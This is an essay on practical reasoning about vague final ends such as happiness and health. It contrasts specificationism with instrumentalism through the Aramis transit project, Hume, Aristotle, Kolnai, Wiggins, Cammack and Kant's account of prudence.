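# Deliberating about vague final ends: how happiness, health and flourishing are specified

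## What is a vague final end, and why is finding means to it not enough?

Practical reasoning is reasoning about what to do. The usual picture of it as a search for means fits poorly when the end is happiness, health, a good marriage or a worthwhile career. Someone who wants to be healthy at eighty, with a bad hip and a love of mountains, has to settle what health would consist in before much of the search can start. Specificationism is the view that settling such a question can itself be reasoning, and that the reasoning is about the end. Instrumentalism is the view that practical reasoning only finds means to ends and neither sets nor assesses the ends themselves.

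The philosopher Elijah Millgram (2008), in *Specificationism*, introduces the problem with a French transport project called Aramis. In the 1970s and 1980s, several French government bodies and their main contractor, Matra, put about half a billion francs into this automated urban railway. A passenger would sit down in a small cabin, key in a destination and travel there without changes or stops. It is easy to like the idea and want it built, but Millgram asks what exactly anyone is supposed to build. No supplier can bid on a part until someone has decided how large the cabins are, how many people they carry and between which places.

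Those decisions soon conflicted. Fabric of Paris' *Transport that never was* (2020), a popular history of abandoned Paris transport schemes, describes the early plan as four-person cabins running at about 50 km/h, with stations 300 metres apart on sidings so that a stopped cabin would not hold up the others. But a cabin needs a good deal of track to reach that speed comfortably, and sidings at such short intervals would have meant doubling the line along its whole length. The designers had to compromise on the speed, the closeness of the stations, the non-stop journeys or the budget, and the phrase "point-to-point travel" did not specify which. By 1977 they had given up the non-stop journeys.

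The backers also wanted different things. In *Etnografía de un caso de «alta tecnología»*, the French sociologist Bruno Latour (1993) reports that the mayor of Paris wanted more or less anything that would run on a disused railway line around the south of the city. The metro drivers' union would have fought an automatic metro, but tolerated Aramis because it looked so unlike one. Engineers at RATP, the Paris transport authority, wanted it to be as different as possible from VAL, Matra's automatic metro in Lille, which had ended their standing as the best metro engineers in France. The project's leaders tried to satisfy everybody by lengthening the cabins to ten seats, raising the planned flow to 10,000 and then 14,000 passengers an hour, and keeping the electronic couplings that let cabins travel together as a train without touching.

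Work stopped at the end of 1987, with a handful of prototype cabins standing at a test site and no line built. Laurier and Philo (1999), in *X-morphising*, mention motors now running in other machines and engineers who took their experience to other projects. In Latour's history *Aramis* (German edition, 2018), the president of RATP describes an attractive and subtle idea that "stayed abstract". A research director at RATP called the trials a technical success, but asked in the same interview why the authority should perfect a system for which it saw no real use in the near future. Other interviewees disputed that the trials had succeeded technically. If the director was right, though, the engineers had found workable means to an end that nobody had settled.

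Money ran short, the government changed and another line became badly overcrowded, so the failure of Aramis cannot simply be put down to vagueness. Latour's own diagnosis is almost the opposite. He faults the engineers for shielding the concept of 1970 from renegotiation, and a technical description from October 1987 repeated it nearly word for word. Parts of that description were exact, down to a minimum curve of 25 metres with passengers aboard. But a description can be that exact and still leave open whom the railway is to serve, and repeating it for seventeen years does not settle the question. Millgram needs only the modest point that someone had to finish deciding what to build, and that this thinking came before most of the search for means.

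### Ends, means and constituents

An end is something a person or system aims at, such as having old friends round on Saturday. A final end is one that a person pursues for its own sake, whether or not it also serves something else. An evening with friends may lower the host's blood pressure, but few hosts would say they invited their friends for that reason.

Telephoning the friends is a causal means, because the calls help bring the evening about but are not part of it. The dinner is a constituent, meaning that having it is itself part of achieving the end rather than a way to bring about a good evening afterwards.

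"A good evening" is also a vague end, because its description leaves open what would count as achieving it in cases that matter for choice. An evening that ends in a fist fight is clearly a failure, but a quiet dinner for five and a party for thirty with dancing might both qualify, and the host can hold only one of them. Suppose the host settles on a long dinner at which everyone can hear everyone else. This is specification, which means replacing a vague end with a more definite version of the same end. The more definite version is also called a specification. A host who cancelled the evening and did the accounts instead would have dropped the end rather than specified it.

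It can be hard to tell whether someone is specifying an end or abandoning it. RATP's technical director told Latour that Aramis made sense only if it stayed pure, and that it lost its interest once anyone diluted it. Matra's engineers wanted to simplify it to be more like VAL. The two sides disagreed partly about whether a simplified Aramis would still be Aramis.

Even a host with perfect knowledge of causes could not yet choose a means. The host might know that five telephone calls will produce the dinner and thirty will produce the party, what each will cost, and how each guest will feel the next morning, but still not know which outcome would be the good evening. We can work out whether an action would achieve an end only if the end is definite enough that some outcomes count as achieving it and others don't. Causal knowledge does help the host rule out versions of the evening that nobody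 can bring about and identify things worth doing on any version, such as tidying the living room. But it cannot settle the choice when the remaining options are different versions of the end.

Aramis is an imperfect example of a vague final end, since hardly anyone wants a railway for its own sake. A planner who is unsure how large the cabins should be can ask what the railway is for. If it is meant to relieve a crowded line, the planner can work out much of the answer from the number of passengers per hour. This method only partly works for a final end. The host could ask which version of the evening would be better for blood pressure, and would learn something, but not what would make it a good evening with friends. Vagueness in a final end is therefore harder to remove, which is why the dispute between specificationists and instrumentalists centres on ends like happiness and friendship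 rather than railways.

### The case for instrumentalism

The eighteenth-century Scottish philosopher David Hume gives the classic statement of the thought behind instrumentalism in *Of the influencing motives of the will*, a section of the *Treatise of Human Nature*. Hume holds that reason only traces relations between ideas, as in arithmetic, and discovers causes and effects. Neither moves anyone to act on its own. A merchant adds up an account to find out what sum will pay a debt, and the addition would serve no purpose if the merchant did not care about paying. The prospect of pleasure or pain moves people to act by producing a desire or an aversion. The desire then extends to whatever reason identifies as a cause of the thing desired. Hume argues that if reason cannot produce an impulse, it cannot resist one either, since only a contrary impulse could do that. He concludes that reason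 "is, and ought only to be the slave of the passions".

A second argument is that a passion cannot be mistaken. For Hume, ideas are true or false depending on whether they agree with the things they represent, and a passion represents nothing. Being angry is, in this respect, like being thirsty or more than five feet tall. People may call a passion unreasonable only when it rests on a belief in something that does not exist, or when the person chooses means that will not achieve the end. Even then, the fault strictly lies in the judgement. If I long for a fruit because I think it delicious, and you convince me that it is not, the longing goes. Hume even holds that it is not contrary to reason to prefer what one acknowledges to be one's own lesser good to the greater, though many later instrumentalists would not accept this.

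Instrumentalism can appeal even to someone who does not share Hume's psychology. A means can be tested by whether it achieves its end. An alarm clock either wakes the sleeper in time for the train or does not, and two people who disagree about whether the journey is worth making can agree about the clock. It is much less clear what anyone could test an end against. It seems that a person could accept all the facts about the world, including what would follow from what, and still want something else. Another end might serve as the test, but if the first end is good only because it serves the second, the first was a means all along and the second is still untested. Instrumentalism also seems decent, because an adviser who sticks to means can help people without telling them how to live.

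Millgram remarks in *Practical Rationality and Division of Labor*, an interview, that almost everyone, not just philosophers, assumes that working out what to do means working out how to attain a goal, and that bureaucracies run on this assumption. Millgram thinks it is a mistake, suited only to creatures about as simple as migrating birds, because people have to learn from experience what is worth wanting. This objection differs from the one about vagueness because it applies even to definite ends, if they come ready-made. The specificationist asks, in Millgram's wording, how to tighten up a loosely specified end to get concrete advice out of it, and that question can arise even when nobody doubts the end's worth.

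Hume's arguments bear only indirectly on this question, because they concern whether reason can oppose or condemn a passion. Most of his examples have definite objects: a fruit, a debt, a scratched finger. He does list a "general appetite to good" among the calm passions, which is about as vague as an end can be, but he does not ask in that section how a person gets from that appetite to choosing one course of action over another. Showing that reason cannot reject an end does not show that reason has no part in making the end definite. It does, however, require anyone who thinks reason has such a part to explain what makes one way of specifying an end more reasonable than another. Both sides claim support from Aristotle, who wrote that people deliberate about what contributes to an end and not about the end.

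### Vague ends and unknown ends

An end can be unknown without being vague. A player in a treasure hunt who has to reach the place named in a sealed envelope has a definite end but does not yet know what it is. Someone who has lost a friend's new address is in much the same position. Only one address is right, and a wrong guess is wrong even before anyone checks it. The remedy is more evidence, such as an old email or a call to the friend's sister.

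A family looking for a good home faces another kind of difficulty. They may learn everything about thirty flats, including the rent, the noise at night and the length of the walk to school, and still not know whether a good home for them is the small one near the grandparents or the large one with a garden an hour away. Visiting another flat may not help, because they have to decide what would count as a good home. A friend sent to choose one for them must either return with questions or start deciding what a good home is, whereas a friend asked for a lost address can just look it up.

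A rough way to tell the two cases apart is to ask whether the question would remain open if the inquirer knew all the facts. The test is rough because the facts include facts about the inquirer. Perhaps the family would have been happier with the garden after a year in each place, and an instrumentalist may say that they wanted it all along without knowing it. Sometimes that is plainly right. A person who claims to have no view about where to live, but is disappointed when the landlord accepts the offer, has discovered a preference. It does not follow that there is always a preference to discover.

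An outsider can easily mistake one case for the other. After fifty interviews, Latour had collected at least twenty accounts of Aramis. In one it was ready for approval, in another it was ready but too expensive to manufacture, and in a third it had been a false innovation from the start. People also gave varying accounts of VAL, but they were all describing one system, which carries passengers whatever anyone thinks of it. Latour found no such common core behind the accounts of Aramis. Most of them concern why the project failed, and some of the speakers had reputations to protect, so they are weak evidence of what people had been aiming at. The conflicting demands of the mayor, the union and the engineers are better evidence. An investigator who searched the files in 1985 to find out which of these was the real Aramis would have been looking for a decision that nobody had yet made.

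Specificationists and instrumentalists can agree that many final ends are vague and that people often have to make them more definite before acting on them. Specificationists hold that people can do this by reasoning about the end itself, and that they may reason well or badly. Instrumentalists hold that making an end more definite is either a search for means to something the person already wants or a choice that reason does not govern.

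## Do we deliberate only about means? Aristotle, Kolnai and Wiggins

Instrumentalists can cite a few lines in the third book of the *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle's main work on how to live, in support of their view. *Aristotle’s Denial of Deliberation about Ends*, by the political theorist Daniela Cammack (2013), starts from the usual translation, in which Aristotle writes that we deliberate about means and not about ends. A doctor "does not deliberate whether he shall heal", an orator does not deliberate about whether to convince people, and a statesman does not deliberate about whether to produce law and order.

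Aristotle then says that people set down an end and deliberate about how to reach it. If several ways are open, they look for the easiest and best. If there is only one, they ask what would bring that about, and work backwards until they come to something they can do straight away. If they meet an impossibility, such as a need for money that they cannot raise, they give up. Aristotle compares this to solving a problem in geometry, where the last thing the geometer finds is the first line to draw. A doctor in the *Metaphysics* reasons in the same way that health in this patient requires an even balance in the body, that the balance requires warmth, and that rubbing produces warmth, and stops there because rubbing is something the doctor can do now.

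On the traditional reading, this makes Aristotle an early instrumentalist. Desire, upbringing or a profession provides the end, and we reason only about how to reach it. Many of Aristotle's admirers dislike this conclusion because, as Cammack explains, it seems to align him with Hume and contradicts his view that the intellect has a large part in living well. Aristotle calls the ultimate end *eudaimonia*, which translators render as happiness or flourishing. He says that people agree on the word but disagree about what it is. If nobody can reason about that disagreement, it is hard to see why Aristotle wrote the ten books of the *Ethics*.

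Part of the trouble is the translation "means" for Aristotle's *ta pros ta telē*, literally "the things toward the ends". Sorabji (1980), in *Aristotle on the Role of Intellect in Virtue*, points out that *pros* does not imply a means, and that choosing what is *pros* a goal may be no more than choosing something related to it. Aristotle also writes that we sometimes look for the means and sometimes for the manner, which Sorabji compares to the difference between choosing a tool and choosing how to use it. So a doctor who never deliberates about whether to heal could still deliberate about much else in healing.

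### Kolnai: other ends in every choice of means

In "Deliberation is of Ends" (*Proceedings of the Aristotelian Society*, 1961–2), the Hungarian-born philosopher Aurel Kolnai disputes Aristotle's view rather than defending it with a better translation. He objects that working out the means to a truly fixed end is hardly deliberation. Suppose that someone has a headache and, for the moment, cares only about getting rid of it. There are three kinds of tablet in the cupboard. The sufferer needs to find out which works best, and a pharmacist will know. Finding out may take some effort, but afterwards there is nothing left to decide.

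People start to deliberate when more than one end matters to them. The examples Cammack collects from Kolnai's paper include relieving a headache and protecting one's stomach. If the tablet that works best is also the hardest on the stomach, then choosing a tablet means choosing between these two ends, although it still looks like a choice of means. Kolnai thinks that other ends enter every choice of means in this way. They are present even in Aristotle's description of deliberation, because his deliberators look for the easiest way, and someone who prefers the easy way presumably wants to keep some time and strength for other things.

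A more recent paper, *Practical Deliberation is Normative*, cites Kolnai for the contrast between instrumental reasoning and deliberation. Instrumental reasoning starts from an intention to achieve some end, passes through beliefs about what would achieve it and finishes with an intention to take those means. Deliberation has to decide between competing ends.

Kolnai's argument may contradict Aristotle less than its title suggests. Kolnai accepts that any one deliberation takes something for granted. He also distinguishes ends from broader "themes" or "interests", and most of his examples of ends are things like buying a dress or an encyclopaedia, which people want partly because of some broader interest. Cammack observes that Aristotle would count nearly all of these as things toward an end. Kolnai's argument is strong for intermediate ends, where a person wants several fairly definite things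 and cannot have them all, but it does less to show that anyone deliberates about health or happiness as such. One of his examples does concern an end that broad. Liberals, radical democrats, communists and fascists can all want a good constitution but disagree about what one would be, and more information about the effects of constitutions would settle only some of their disagreement.

Weighing ends is also somewhat paradoxical. We weigh things on a scale to learn a weight they already have. If relief from the headache and the safety of the stomach already had fixed weights for the sufferer, comparing them would be more fact-finding, which by Kolnai's own standard is hardly deliberation. If they have no weights until the sufferer chooses, it is hard to see what the weighing consists in. So deliberation about ends seems to be either calculation or an arbitrary choice that we describe as weighing.

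The dilemma assumes that the ends stay fixed while the person deliberates, but often they don't. The sufferer may ask what protecting the stomach amounts to today, and realise that the worry was about ulcers, not an hour's mild discomfort, and that one tablet will not cause an ulcer. The sufferer has then resolved the conflict by making one of the ends more definite, without consulting a scale or inventing a weight. Millgram's (2001) anthology *Varieties of Practical Reasoning* prints Kolnai's paper directly before the one that made this kind of thinking the centre of a theory of deliberation.

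### Wiggins: the search for a specification

In *Deliberation and Practical Reason* (1980, first published in 1975–6), the English philosopher David Wiggins, unlike Kolnai, thinks that Aristotle was right, because a thing can be "toward the end" in two senses. A cloak is toward the end of covering the body when one is cold, and a drug is toward the end of relieving pain. These are causal means to an end that is specific and settled. But the constituents of an end, whose existence wholly or partly achieves it, are also toward it. Wiggins cites, among other passages, the doctor's reasoning in the *Metaphysics*, where Aristotle says that the warmth in the patient's body is either a part of health or leads to a part of it. The rubbing that produces the warmth is a causal means, the warmth may be a constituent, and the doctor considers both in a single train of thought.

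If the constituents of an end count as things toward it, then Aristotle's denial that we deliberate about ends rules out much less than it seems to. He denies that the doctor asks whether to heal, but the doctor can still ask what being well would consist in for this patient.

Wiggins finds support in Aristotle's remark that choice discriminates characters better than actions do. This would be odd if choice concerned only instruments, since a poisoner and a pharmacist could choose the same scales without revealing anything about their characters. But if people's choices embody their views of what a good life is, then the choices of self-indulgent people reveal their characters by showing what they mistakenly think the end is. On this reading, discovering and specifying the end is partly an intellectual problem. Wiggins also stresses that for Aristotle we wish for the good because we think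 it good, whereas Hume would have reversed the order.

In the passage that later writers quote most, Wiggins turns from Aristotle's example of the doctor to ordinary, non-technical decisions. A person typically starts with an extremely vague description of something they want, such as a good life, a satisfying profession, an interesting holiday or an amusing evening. The problem is to see what would count as an adequate specification of it that they can also put into practice. Wiggins agrees with Aristotle that deliberation is a search, but says "it is a search for the best specification", and that until the person has one "there is no room for means".

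Suppose that a teacher has two free weeks in August and £1,500, and wants an interesting holiday. Her want is vague, but it rules out a fortnight of marking essays and probably a fortnight on a sunbed. It doesn't specify a holiday she could book.

She then considers candidate specifications of an interesting holiday: a sailing course in Brittany, a solo walk along the Pyrenees, or a trip to Naples, where a friend who studied architecture could show her the churches. Each would be an interesting holiday, not a causal means to one.

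Some candidates then turn out to be impracticable. The sailing school, for example, has no places until September, which is the kind of fact a travel agent can supply. The walk in the Pyrenees is practicable, since she can afford it and is fit enough, but when she pictures the sixth evening alone with a tin of sardines, she finds the prospect dreary. She has learned something about the walk, and also that she wants people to talk to on her holiday. She can now describe her end a little more definitely, as "somewhere with a past, in the company of people who know about it", and Naples fits this description well.

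Then her father telephones. He left a fishing village in Galicia, in north-west Spain, forty years ago and hardly ever mentions it. While they are talking about something else, he asks what the weather is like there in August. She could look it up and tell him it is about 22 degrees, but it strikes her that he would like to go and will not ask, and that she has wondered about the place all her life. Galicia was not on her list, but once she has noticed what his question was about, ten days in the village with her father, among people who remember him, looks like a better version of what she wanted than Naples does.

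There is little room for means in the ordinary sense until this point. She needs two flights to Santiago, a hired car and a room. The only guest house in the village has just four nights free, which sends her back to the specification. She could decide that only a holiday spent entirely in the village will do, or that it would be as good to spend four nights there and the rest in the ports along the coast where her grandfather sold fish. She chooses the second. Wiggins expects people to return from means to specification in this way, perhaps several times before they act. Most of the interest and difficulty of deliberation lies in finding the specification, and the travel arrangements are a technical matter that follows.

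As with the simplified Aramis, we can ask whether the teacher has specified her end or replaced it with another. If she went to Galicia purely out of duty, expecting to be bored, she would have given up the interesting holiday for her father's sake. Wiggins does not offer a sharp test for telling the two apart. In this case, she is really curious about the village, and she can truthfully say that this trip is what an interesting holiday would be for her this year.

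### Situational appreciation

On the telephone, the teacher exercised what Wiggins calls "situational appreciation", the ability to see which features of a situation matter for deciding what to do. Wiggins connects it with Aristotle's *aisthēsis*, or perception. A person may need imagination to see which of many concerns a situation touches, and someone with more practical wisdom will bring more of the pertinent concerns to bear on it.

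In Aristotle's account of how thought leads to action, this ability helps a person arrive at the premises they act on. Wiggins (1980), in *Weakness of Will, Commensurability, and the Objects of Deliberation and Desire*, describes the practical syllogism, a pattern with two premises whose conclusion is an action. One premise concerns what is good and the other what is possible. In the teacher's case, the first might be that it would be good to see the village with her father while he can still show it to her. The second is that they are both free in August and can afford the flights. Anyone could draw the conclusion from these premises, but arriving at them was hard, and she did so because a remark about the weather struck her as important.

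A general rule would not have done this for her. "Take your parents back to where they were born" would be bad advice to someone whose mother had fled the place. Adding exceptions helps only with the cases the rule's author has thought of, and someone still has to recognise when an exception applies. Aristotle makes a similar point about food in the sixth book of the *Ethics*. Someone who knows that light meat is healthy, but not which meats are light, will not make anyone healthy. A person with experience who knows only that chicken is healthy will do better.

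Perception in this sense is fallible, since the father might have been making small talk. The teacher can check by asking him. It is reasonable to call this an appreciation of the situation, rather than a feeling about it, partly because there was something to notice or get wrong. It is harder to say whether perception can be the standard for choosing between specifications when there is no such fact to check.

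### Why not use decision theory?

Formal decision theory offers a different way of deciding what to do. The standard version starts with the available actions, their possible outcomes, the probability of each outcome given each action, and a utility function, which assigns each outcome a number measuring how good it is. To evaluate an action, we multiply each outcome's utility by its probability given that action and add up the results. The best action is the one with the highest total.

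Suppose the teacher gives Naples an 8 if the weather is bearable and a 2 if it is too hot to leave the hotel, and thinks these equally likely. Naples then scores 0.5 × 8 + 0.5 × 2 = 5. If she gives Galicia a guaranteed 6, she should go to Galicia. But an hour earlier Galicia was not among her options, and she had no score for it until she had understood her father's question and thought about what she wanted from the fortnight. If she had done the sum before the telephone rang, she would have chosen Naples, and nothing in the calculation would have shown that she had left something out.

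Wiggins has several reasons to doubt that a theory of this kind could replace deliberation. People usually ask what to do because of a particular situation, not because they want to maximise something. Their concerns need not form a complete and consistent system with relative weights already settled. A woman may care about her father, her friend in Naples and her own rest, and there may be no fact, before a particular case arises, about how much of one she would give up for another. Wiggins thinks it makes sense for our ideals to stay partly unfinished, since we are finite and face an open-ended range of situations we cannot foresee, so he does not regard this incompleteness as a defect. He also suspects that some people want a science of rational choice because it would spare them the strain of thinking and the distress of feeling that hard decisions involve. This may well be true of some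 of the theory's users, but it concerns their motives and does not count against the theory.

Decision theorists have a reasonable reply. Most of them claim to show people what follows from their valuations and when these conflict, not what to value, and that can be very useful. A teacher who prefers Galicia to Naples, Naples to Brittany and Brittany to Galicia has a problem, because her preferences are circular. If her preferences are consistent once she has deliberated, numbers can represent them. Wiggins can accept all of this, but he objects to the idea that the numbers could come first. If we can write down the utility function only after the deliberation is over, then the theory describes the result of deliberation but not the process that produced it. The disagreement is sharper where people have to fix the numbers in advance, for instance because somebody else will act on them without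 being able to consult the people who set them.

### Did Aristotle think so?

For some decades, most scholars of Aristotle have read him much as Wiggins does, and several add that people deliberate about their ends at a different time. On their account, a doctor treating patients does not deliberate about whether to heal, but once deliberated about whether to become a doctor. Cammack thinks these scholars are wrong on both counts. In her view, Aristotle meant exactly what he wrote, that we do not deliberate about ends, and his readers mistakenly assumed that whatever we do not deliberate about must be beyond reason.

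Her argument depends on how narrowly Aristotle understands deliberation. He holds that we deliberate only about practical matters in our own power. Nobody deliberates about the solstices, the weather or finding treasure, and a Greek does not deliberate about the constitution of the Scythians, although human beings made it. Aristotle applies the same restriction to choice. In the *Eudemian Ethics*, he writes that nobody chooses to be healthy. People wish to be healthy, and they choose to take a walk or sit down for the sake of health. Walking is up to them, but health follows, at best, only if the walk and much else go well.

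Cammack then looks at the verbs Aristotle uses for his own inquiries into happiness. He writes of considering, examining, searching for and defining it. She finds no passage in which he uses the verb for deliberating about it, and knows of none elsewhere in surviving ancient Greek literature. This is evidence from silence, but it is stronger because Aristotle returns to the subject so often. He also repeats several times that deliberation concerns what is toward the end. Cammack asks why he would have insisted on distinguishing this from the end itself if it included settling what counts as the end. Surely, she says, to deliberate about what counts as the end is to deliberate about the end.

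According to Cammack, the end is not in our power because nature has settled it. Human beings pursue flourishing, and its constituents, such as health, friendship, honour and virtue, seem good to them by nature. Life would be poorer without friendship, whatever anyone decided. Bad people share the same ultimate end as everyone else but misunderstand it, especially the place of virtue in it. Here Cammack is closer to Wiggins than her disagreement with him suggests, since he too speaks of misconceptions of the end. But they differ about which ability has failed. Cammack thinks that bad character has clouded *nous*, the intellect's capacity to apprehend things as they are, and that better deliberation would not have helped.

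Wiggins and Cammack both cite the same sentence from the sixth book of the *Ethics*. In the translation that Wiggins uses, excellence in deliberation is correct perception of what conduces to the end, "whereof practical wisdom is a true judgment". The grammar allows "whereof" to refer either to the end or to what conduces to it. If it refers to the end, practical wisdom judges the end correctly, which supports Wiggins. If it refers to what conduces to the end, the sentence repeats the restriction from the third book and supports Cammack.

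The evidence of vocabulary seems to me to favour Cammack on what Aristotle meant by "deliberate".

It has less bearing on whether his own account leaves room for what Wiggins describes. Not everything has to fall on the "toward" side of the distinction. The teacher can take it as settled that she wants an interesting holiday, while everything she considers is toward that end.

A further difficulty for Wiggins's reading is that Aristotle's deliberators choose things for the sake of the end, and a specification is not always chosen for that reason. If the teacher decides that her interesting holiday must cost no more than £1,500, she makes the end more definite, but she does not keep to the budget to make the holiday interesting. Aristotle's deliberation also finishes with something the deliberator can do now. Settling on Galicia is progress, but the teacher has not chosen anything in his sense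 until she can book the flight.

Other readings give deliberation a wider scope in Aristotle. Vigo (2012), in *Deliberación y decisión según Aristóteles*, distinguishes two kinds of choice in his work. One concerns a particular action in a particular situation and follows a "descending" deliberation about means. The other concerns medium- and long-term goals, and ultimately a whole way of life, and goes with an "ascending" deliberation. Vigo uses this distinction to explain why Aristotle denies choice to children and animals. They plainly pick one thing over another, but they do not act on a picture of their life as a whole. If this is right, Aristotle's deliberators can consider their long-term goals and way of life as well as particular actions, even if flourishing itself is never something they decide on.

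Another objection is that Wiggins treats the virtues as parts of happiness, with no higher end above them. On his view, when honesty and kindness conflict, no common end can settle the matter, so we must rely on situational appreciation alone. But in the tenth book of the *Ethics*, Aristotle says that perfect happiness is contemplation, the activity of the highest virtue, which people love only for its own sake. A life of the other virtues is happy in a secondary way. Thomas Aquinas took this ranking seriously in his commentary. On such a reading, conflicts between virtues are easier to resolve because the virtues share an end beyond themselves.

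The objection is weaker than it looks. Aristotle says that we want the virtues both for themselves and for the sake of happiness, but we can want the constituents of an end in the same way. A pianist plays the slow movement for its own sake and also for the sake of playing the sonata. Even someone who accepts that contemplation comes first must judge whether to close the book when a neighbour is ill, so the ranking would reduce the need for situational appreciation but not remove it.

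### What Wiggins can do without Aristotle

Even if Cammack is right about Aristotle, this helps instrumentalists less than they might hope. On her reading, Aristotle thinks that reason apprehends ends, so they are not left to desire. She allows that reason may also specify them, and denies only that this is deliberation. Much of her disagreement with Wiggins would disappear if he called his subject "reflection on ends" instead of "deliberation".

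Some of it would remain, because Cammack also objects to Wiggins's account of ordinary decisions. She argues that language is a shared enterprise, so there is no such thing as what counts as an amusing evening for me. A trip to the pub, a game of pool and a night of television are possible means to an amusing evening. If none of them appeals, we can decide against them without defining the phrase more precisely. In her view, anyone who does define it is doing philosophy, not practical reasoning.

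She is right that nobody needs a definition, but Wiggins does not require one. Two people can agree on what "a comfortable shoe" means and still need different shoes. The teacher knew what "interesting holiday" meant before she thought of Brittany, and the telephone call did not change her understanding of the words. She found out, or decided, what would be an interesting holiday for her and her father that August. She would still need this step if we called the trip a means to the holiday, because nobody could work out that it was the right means by studying the effects of trips to Galicia.

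Cammack's treatment of medicine raises the same issue with more at stake. She takes up another scholar's question about whether doctors' purpose is to prolong life whatever the consequences, to spare pain, to allocate society's resources, or to explain the options and let the patient decide. She replies that for a particular patient, these are competing means to treating the patient well. As general accounts of what medicine is for, they are matters for the whole community to deliberate about and settle through law and convention. The second part of her reply concedes a lot, because a community that deliberates about whether medicine should prolong life or spare pain is deliberating about a vague end. If a parliament can do this, it is not obvious why a patient and a doctor cannot do some of it too.

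If this reading of Aristotle fails, Wiggins does lose something. The standard interpretation gives specificationists a respectable ancestor, and some of them also draw on Aristotle's ideas. The American philosopher Henry Richardson, in the 1986 dissertation *Rational Deliberation of Ends*, asks how anyone can avoid specifying an end arbitrarily, and reconstructs Aristotle's notion of practical wisdom to find an answer. In Cammack's version of Aristotle, nature provides the standard. There is a fact about what human flourishing consists in, and a person who leaves friendship out of it has made a mistake. Without such a fact, Wiggins needs another account of what it is to specify an end badly.

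His account partly fits the teacher's case. If she had taken her father's question for small talk, she would have missed something true about him that mattered by her own standards. But suppose her father had never telephoned, and both Naples and a cheaper week in Palermo had passed every check she could think of. Presumably nothing in nature settles the choice between them, and it is not clear that anything in the situation would be left for her to notice.

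## Why did Kant think that no skill can secure happiness?

The teacher made every check she could think of and still could not tell whether Naples or Palermo would make the better holiday. The German philosopher Immanuel Kant thought that people face a similar problem with their whole lives, because everyone wants to be happy but nobody can say definitely what that would take. He argues for this in a few pages of the *Groundwork for the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785), a short book about the supreme principle of morality. He discusses happiness there mainly to contrast it with duty, so scholars have had to reconstruct much of his view from scattered remarks.

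In the *Groundwork*, Kant treats happiness as the satisfaction of all a person's inclinations added together. In a later work, *The Metaphysical Elements of Ethics*, he also describes it as satisfaction with one's condition, together with certainty that the satisfaction will last. This is different from what Aristotle meant by flourishing. A thoroughly bad person could be happy in Kant's sense, though Kant thinks that no impartial spectator could enjoy the sight.

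### Skill, prudence and morality

For Kant, an imperative states what it would be good to do, for someone who does not always do it. A perfectly good being would need no imperatives. A hypothetical imperative holds only if a person wants something else, as "boil the water first" holds for someone who wants tea, while a categorical imperative would hold whatever the person wanted. Kant divides hypothetical imperatives into rules of skill and counsels of prudence.

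A rule of skill is an instruction for achieving some definite end that a person might have, whether or not that end is good. The physician's instructions for curing a patient and the poisoner's instructions for killing one are of equal worth as rules of skill, since each achieves its purpose perfectly. Kant complains that parents, not knowing what their children will want in later life, have them learn how to do all sorts of things but commonly neglect to teach them to judge which things are worth wanting. He evidently thinks people can judge this well or badly, though he does not explain how.

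Happiness differs from the ends of skill because we can assume that every human being has it as an end. It makes sense to ask a patient whether she wants to learn Greek, but nobody needs to ask whether she wants to be happy. Kant calls skill in choosing the means to one's own greatest well-being "prudence". Its instructions are counsels because each holds only for people who count what the counsel aims at as part of their happiness. In a footnote, he distinguishes this kind of prudence from worldly prudence, which is skill in getting others to serve one's purposes. Someone who has worldly prudence but cannot combine those purposes to their own lasting advantage is clever and sly, but on the whole imprudent.

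Moral commands are categorical. If the only reason to follow the rule "do not make a lying promise" is that people will stop trusting you when they find out, the rule is a counsel of prudence, and you could ignore it whenever you were sure of not being caught. As a moral command, the rule would apply even then.

### Willing the end and willing the means

Kant next asks how each kind of imperative can bind anyone, and he finds the answer easy for imperatives of skill. Whoever wills an end also wills the indispensable means to it that are in their power, as far as reason decides what they do. He calls this proposition analytic, meaning that its truth follows from the concepts in it, as with "a widow has been married". A person who wills a result, rather than just wishing for it, already thinks of it as something they will bring about, and so thinks of themselves as acting to bring it about.

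Kant's example is dividing a line into two equal parts. The sure method is to draw two arcs from its endpoints. Finding this method takes geometry, because no one could discover it by analysing the concept of wanting to divide a line. Geometry, for Kant, consists of synthetic propositions, which add something to the concepts they start from. But if someone fully wills the division and knows that only the arcs will achieve it, it follows from the concept of willing that they will draw the arcs.

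This may be too easy. If everyone who really wills an end wills the means, then people who never practise the piano do not really will to play it, and it is hard to see how anyone could break the rule. Kant's qualification about reason leaves some room for failure, but he says little about what that failure would be. Korsgaard argues in *How We Can Be Free* that he was mistaken to worry about how the categorical imperative can bind us while not worrying about how hypothetical imperatives can.

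Kant separates prudence from skill because he thinks nobody can give a determinate concept of happiness. If that were easy, he says, imperatives of prudence would be just as analytic as those of skill and would coincide with them entirely. A person who wills to be happy would will the means to happiness, just as a geometer who wills to bisect a line wills the arcs needed to do it. Kant accepts this inference from end to means, but thinks happiness is too indefinite an end for it to start from.

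### Why the concept of happiness is indeterminate

Kant's explanation is that the elements of happiness all come from experience, but the idea of happiness is of an absolute whole, a maximum of well-being in the present and in every future condition. A man learns by living that he sleeps badly in cities, likes his brother's company for a few days at a time, and enjoys work that he can finish. However many such things he learns, he cannot learn from experience which combination of them would give him the greatest well-being over a life he has not yet lived.

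Kant then considers four things that people commonly want. Wealth may bring worry, envy and harassment. Insight might only reveal unavoidable evils that are now hidden, or add new needs to desires that are already troublesome enough. A long life could be a long misery. Even health, which seems the safest of the four, can do harm, since Kant observes that bodily discomfort has often kept people from excesses that perfect health would have let them fall into.

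Kant thinks we can only give advice about how to be happy. He recommends diet, frugality, politeness and restraint because we know from experience that they promote well-being on average. But it doesn't follow that a given person must save money or go to bed early to be happy, in the way that a geometer must draw arcs to bisect a line. Kant thinks it is impossible to determine, with certainty and for everyone, which action will make a rational being happy. He concludes that happiness is "an ideal not of reason but of imagination".

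Englert explains in *How a Kantian Ideal Can Be Practical* that for Kant an idea gives a general rule, while an ideal is an idea that we think of as a single, fully determined individual. One example would be a perfectly wise person, whose wisdom is specified in every respect. Happiness would have to be fully determined in the same way, since it covers the whole of a life. But reason does not give us a picture of it, so we compose one from things we have enjoyed or seen others enjoy. Someone who imagines a happy old age may see a house by the sea, a table under a tree and several grandchildren. The picture feels complete, but it leaves out who does the shopping, whether the grandchildren's parents get along, and what there is to do in winter.

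How far this argument applies depends on the word "maximum". Many people would settle for being happy enough, and for them diet, frugality and decent company might almost be sufficient. Kant uses a more modest standard when he says that we should look after our happiness because a discontented person is easily tempted to neglect duties. That standard requires a tolerable life, and people know a fair amount about what makes life intolerable. Without the maximum, people would therefore have much less need to trace an endless series of consequences, but they would still have to decide what counts as enough, which Kant does not discuss in these pages.

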